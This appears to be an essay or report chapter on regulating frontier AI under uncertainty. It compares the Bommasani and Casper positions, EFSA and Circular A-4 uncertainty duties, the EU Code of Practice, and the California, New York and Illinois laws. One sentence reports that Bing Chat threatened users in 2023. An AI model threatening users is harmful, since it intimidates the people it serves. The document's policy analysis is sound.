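Governments may impose useless burdens if they regulate AI early, or act too late if they wait for better evidence. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill on advanced AI, and wrote that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". He also asked for expert advice, which Bommasani and colleagues delivered in June 2025.

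They do not want governments to wait until AI has hurt people. Evidence-based policy in medicine often relies on randomised trials, but they consider the science of testing AI too immature for that standard. They therefore count simulations, forecasts, adversarial tests and the history of other technologies as evidence, along with observed harm. They also recommend rules that produce more evidence, such as duties to disclose safety practices and report incidents.

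In a 2024 article, Bommasani and 16 others made a stricter version of the case, arguing that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell respond in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that existing evidence is a biased sample, so relying on it would lead governments to neglect some dangers.

Part of the bias comes from companies choosing what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong. The bias also comes from researchers studying what is easy to measure. They can easily find openly hostile statements about a group of people in a model's answers, but the subtler associations that remain after training are harder to detect.

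Unprecedented dangers leave the least evidence. Casper and colleagues point to the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine flights before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986. Nine successes in nine flights are compatible, at the 95% level, with a failure rate of up to 28% per flight. Even the 24 flights that all the shuttles had completed by then were compatible with a rate of up to 12%, so that record was far from proof of safety.

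Casper and colleagues conclude that ignorance can justify some kinds of regulation. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a duty to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing information. Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures, including model registration, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the EU had nine of these fully in place in February 2025, and the US federal government had one.

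This argument is strongest against selective disclosure. Waiting doesn't help if the evidence already exists inside a company that has no reason to publish it. The company may even have a reason not to write it down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning businesses that an engineer's email about a possible fault could later help an opponent in court.

They are less convincing about costs. They call the risk of burdening the wrong companies with paperwork "practically negligible" compared with the large-scale risks of AI. That may be true of registration, but outside assessments and continuous monitoring cost much more. A process rule can also create false confidence, as the Nimrod safety case did. The Challenger example shows that a clean record is weak evidence of safety, but it doesn't show that every untested technology is dangerous.

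Casper and colleagues also object that five of the 2024 article's 17 writers had company ties that the article didn't disclose. The writers later added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but it didn't name the companies. This is a reason to examine their argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. The tobacco industry's history is a similar reason for care. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". Tobacco companies did use such demands to delay action, but some people who ask for proof really want it.

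By 2025 the two camps agreed on many practical steps, including disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. They still disagree about when to restrict what developers may build or release. In that debate, "a high evidentiary standard" could mean either that harm must be highly probable or that the evidence must be good. If good evidence showed a 5% chance of a catastrophe, a government could act under the second reading but not the first. The second reading is easier to defend when overlooking a real danger would do far more harm than a false alarm.

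### Duties that already exist

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on risks in food, has required its experts to analyse uncertainty since its 2018 guidance. They must identify what they are unsure about and state the combined effect on their conclusion, in numbers as far as possible. If they can't quantify an uncertainty, they must describe it without words that imply a probability. EFSA's probability terms, unlike the IPCC's, don't overlap. For example, "likely" means 66–90% and "very likely" means 90–95%.

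Some food laws require a plain yes or no from EFSA. The guidance allows an unqualified conclusion when the experts are certain enough for the purpose, and the analysis behind it stays in the assessment. Officials can then use the simple answer, and anyone who doubts it can still find the qualifiers there.

A legal rule can be definite even when the finding behind it is openly uncertain. In 2021 EFSA's experts could not rule out that titanium dioxide, a white colouring, damages DNA, so they no longer considered it safe in food. The EU banned it as a food additive the next year. It still allowed the colouring in medicines, where a sudden ban could have caused shortages, and told the European Commission to review that decision within three years. Great Britain did not adopt the ban, which shows that stating the uncertainty doesn't settle what to do about it.

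Circular A-4 is the White House budget office's guidance to US federal agencies on analysing the costs and benefits of proposed rules. The office issued it in 2003 and revised it in November 2023. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to withdraw the revision and restore the 2003 text. Under that text, agencies should present a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty for rules with economic effects of at least $1 billion a year. For smaller rules they can often use a simpler method, such as changing one assumption at a time to see whether the result holds.

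That cut-off is hard to apply to rare disasters. Suppose an AI rule would prevent an accident costing $50 billion. If the accident has a 1% chance each year, the rule prevents an expected loss of $500 million a year, which is below the cut-off. At 4%, it prevents an expected loss of $2 billion a year, which is above it. So an agency that doesn't know the probability can't be sure whether it needs to do the full analysis, even though that is when the analysis would be most useful.

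There is little evidence that either duty leads to better decisions. Anyone can check whether an assessment includes a range, and experiments by Budescu and by Wintle and colleagues suggest that putting numbers beside probability words helps readers understand them. But neither duty requires the final decision-maker to use the range. People also don't agree on what would count as success, as SAPEA found with scientific advice in general. The best argument for these duties is that they create a record that courts, opponents and later officials can compare with the decision.

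### What the EU code requires

AI developers face fewer duties of this kind. The most detailed provisions are in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which covers the most advanced models. The code's drafting chairs call it "a voluntary tool" in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the binding AI Act, but following it is not conclusive proof.

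Developers that sign the code must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted safety framework. They must publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The framework must estimate when the developer will have a model in a higher risk tier than any of its existing models. The developer may express this estimate as "time ranges or probability distributions", but must give reasons for it, including "underlying assumptions and uncertainties".

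The code also requires developers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for weak tests and for safeguards that people may get around. Before release, developers must tell the AI Office the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. These are similar to the lapse conditions in a safety case. With some exceptions, developers also need independent outside evaluators.

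Developers have to assess every 12 months whether the framework is still adequate, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think it isn't. The earlier trigger matters because findings about AI can go out of date well within a year. Each update needs a changelog that describes "how and why" the framework changed.

The code covers all five features that would keep uncertainty in view: ranges, margins, assumptions, updating and outside review. Its weakness is that developers choose many of the details. A margin that is "appropriate" for one company could be trivial for another, and the AI Office would have to judge each one.

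### What the American state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. All three define a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition gives numeric thresholds for severity but requires only that the probability be "material", so two developers could reasonably disagree about whether a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 qualifies.

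| Feature | EU code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error ranges | Optional for forecasts of risk tiers | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Safety margins | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Stated assumptions | Required for those forecasts | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Updating | Every 12 months, or sooner with good reason | "At least once per year" | "At least once per year" | "At least once per year" |
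| Outside review | Outside evaluation, with exceptions | Developer discloses how far it used any | Developer discloses how far it used any | Yearly audit of compliance |

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten subjects, including "defining and assessing thresholds". Before or when it releases a model, it must also publish "summaries" of its risk assessments and their results. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has slightly stronger wording, requiring the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same subjects. A detailed description could still leave out how uncertain the results are.

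Suppose a developer tests its model five times on a dangerous task, sees no success and publishes a success rate of 0%. That is the correct observed rate, but the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 45%. All three states ban a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk", and a court might decide that a bare 0% is misleading. The developer would reply that it made the statement in good faith, which is a defence only if the statement was also reasonable. The ban therefore gives developers some reason to publish the number of attempts, but an explicit duty to do so would be clearer.

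The laws also make a developer's own promises binding. In New York and Illinois, a large developer that violates its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. This makes existing promises more credible but gives developers a reason to promise less, because a developer can be penalized for missing a tenfold safety margin only if it committed to one. A legal minimum for what frameworks must contain would reduce this problem.

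Requirements for outside review have been hard to pass into law. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier version of SB 53 required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the final law only makes developers describe how they use outside assessors and disclose "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer that used none could comply by saying so. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's negotiators also dropped an audit requirement.

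Illinois kept a requirement for independent audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the only one of the three states to require them, starting in 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. Large developers must also publish their risk summaries in a computer-readable form "to facilitate verification of model claims".

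The audit covers "compliance with the requirements of this Section", which is different from checking the risk estimates. If a developer's framework calls for five attempts at the dangerous task and the developer makes five, the auditor could report full compliance without mentioning the 45%. Another part of the Act lets Illinois accept a federal law as a substitute only if that law requires audits that cover a developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks". Legislators may have meant the Illinois audits to cover this too, but the operative section doesn't clearly require it.

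The rules on reporting incidents handle uncertainty better. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it. Illinois and New York allow 72 hours. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that in Illinois the 72 hours start when the developer learns enough to establish a "reasonable belief" that an incident occurred, so the developer can't wait for certainty. Early reports will contain more mistakes, but all three laws let developers amend their reports. The duty to report within 72 hours is definite, while the trigger and the right to amend allow for uncertainty.

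None of these reviews changes the law automatically, and legislators can ignore their recommendations. California's technology department must recommend updates to the law's main definitions from 2027, "to ensure that they accurately reflect technological developments". Offices in New York and Illinois will recommend changes in their annual reports from 2028 and 2029. New York's Act also has a section on rulemaking, which may let its office add requirements without a new law.

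Members of Congress put forward three proposals in late 2026. The state laws already provide for federal rules on incident reporting, and Illinois has the most demanding test for accepting them. A federal law that met the Illinois test would extend outside audits nationwide, but the test doesn't include error ranges or stated assumptions, so Congress would have to add those.

### The price of rules that change

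Rules that change with the evidence make it harder for companies to plan. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Neither version had taken effect by then. The rewritten version defined a large developer by revenue instead of computing power and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A developer that had begun preparing for the first version had to redo some of that work.

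These changes brought New York closer to California and had little to do with new evidence about risk. California had cut its own maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million late in the process, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. Circular A-4 also changed with the administration. The 2023 version generally discounted future benefits at 2% a year, while the 2003 version uses 3% and 7%. At 2%, preventing $100 million of harm in 50 years is worth about $37 million today, but at 7% it is worth about $3.4 million. A change that large can reverse the case for a rule without any new finding about the danger.

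Drafters can limit the disruption by specifying which parts of a duty may change. In the invented duty, the regulator can revise the test plans in the annex every year, but the requirement to run a filter stays the same. Drafters could also require the regulator to name the new evidence behind each revision, which wouldn't prevent politically motivated revisions but would make them easier to recognise.

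Each review gives lobbyists another opportunity to influence the outcome. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence that people submit to US regulators, describes the danger of information capture, in which companies use the volume and complexity of information to gain control over a decision. It distinguishes "issue advocates", who offer evidence that narrows the options to those they favour, from "honest brokers", who broaden the options by presenting diverse views. A large developer can afford advocates at every review, but a university researcher may manage to respond to only one. Paying independent experts to respond would help to correct this imbalance.

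The default outcome when a review fails matters even more. Suppose a law expires every two years unless legislators renew it, and they have a 70% chance of agreeing each time. The chance that it survives three renewals is 0.7³, or about 34%, even if the evidence never changes. Opponents can end such a law just by delaying its renewal. If the law instead stays in force until legislators change it, supporters can keep it by delaying, and a useless burden may last for decades.

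An expiry date therefore suits a burdensome rule based on limited evidence, if the harm it addresses would be reversible. For severe and irreversible harms, it is safer to require a review without making the rule expire. Making a developer's permission expire has the opposite effect. If Model M's safety case lapses after six months, delay hurts the developer, which has both the information and the incentive to renew it.

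Developers may also manipulate the uncertainty statements. They benefit from making the range look narrow if a rule compares its upper bound with a limit, and wide if the regulator has to prove danger. A cautious lawyer might attach "results may not reflect real-world use" to every number, which is true but too general to help the regulator judge how uncertain any particular number is.

Repeated testing is harder to spot. If a developer runs 20 series of 59 attempts on a model that succeeds 5% of the time and reports only the best series, its chance of being able to report one with no successes rises from 5% to about 63%. The invented annex therefore requires developers to register a plan first. The regulator would also need access to the testing records, since a developer could run practice tests before registering.

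Regulators can reward honest forecasts by comparing them with what happens. Suppose a developer believes there is a 30% chance that someone will get around its filters within six months. The regulator charges a fee proportional to the square of the forecast's error, counting a breach as 1 and no breach as 0. If the developer reports 30%, its expected fee is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21 units. If it reports 5%, the expected fee rises to 0.3 × 0.95² + 0.7 × 0.05², or about 0.27. The honest report has the lowest expected fee. This works for events that happen often enough to check forecasts against outcomes, such as breaches of filters, but not for catastrophes. The regulator also has to find out about breaches, and the fee must be large enough to outweigh the commercial value of looking safe.

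Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file "if-then" plans, stating what they would do in given scenarios. Some would post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. People who disagree about whether a danger will arise could still agree on what to do if it does. But Mengesha also explains that companies resist such commitments because ambiguity preserves their bargaining power, and because a badly chosen trigger can cause false alarms that lead to pressure for weaker standards. If companies could write their own triggers, they would probably commit to very little, so a public authority would have to set at least some of the triggers.
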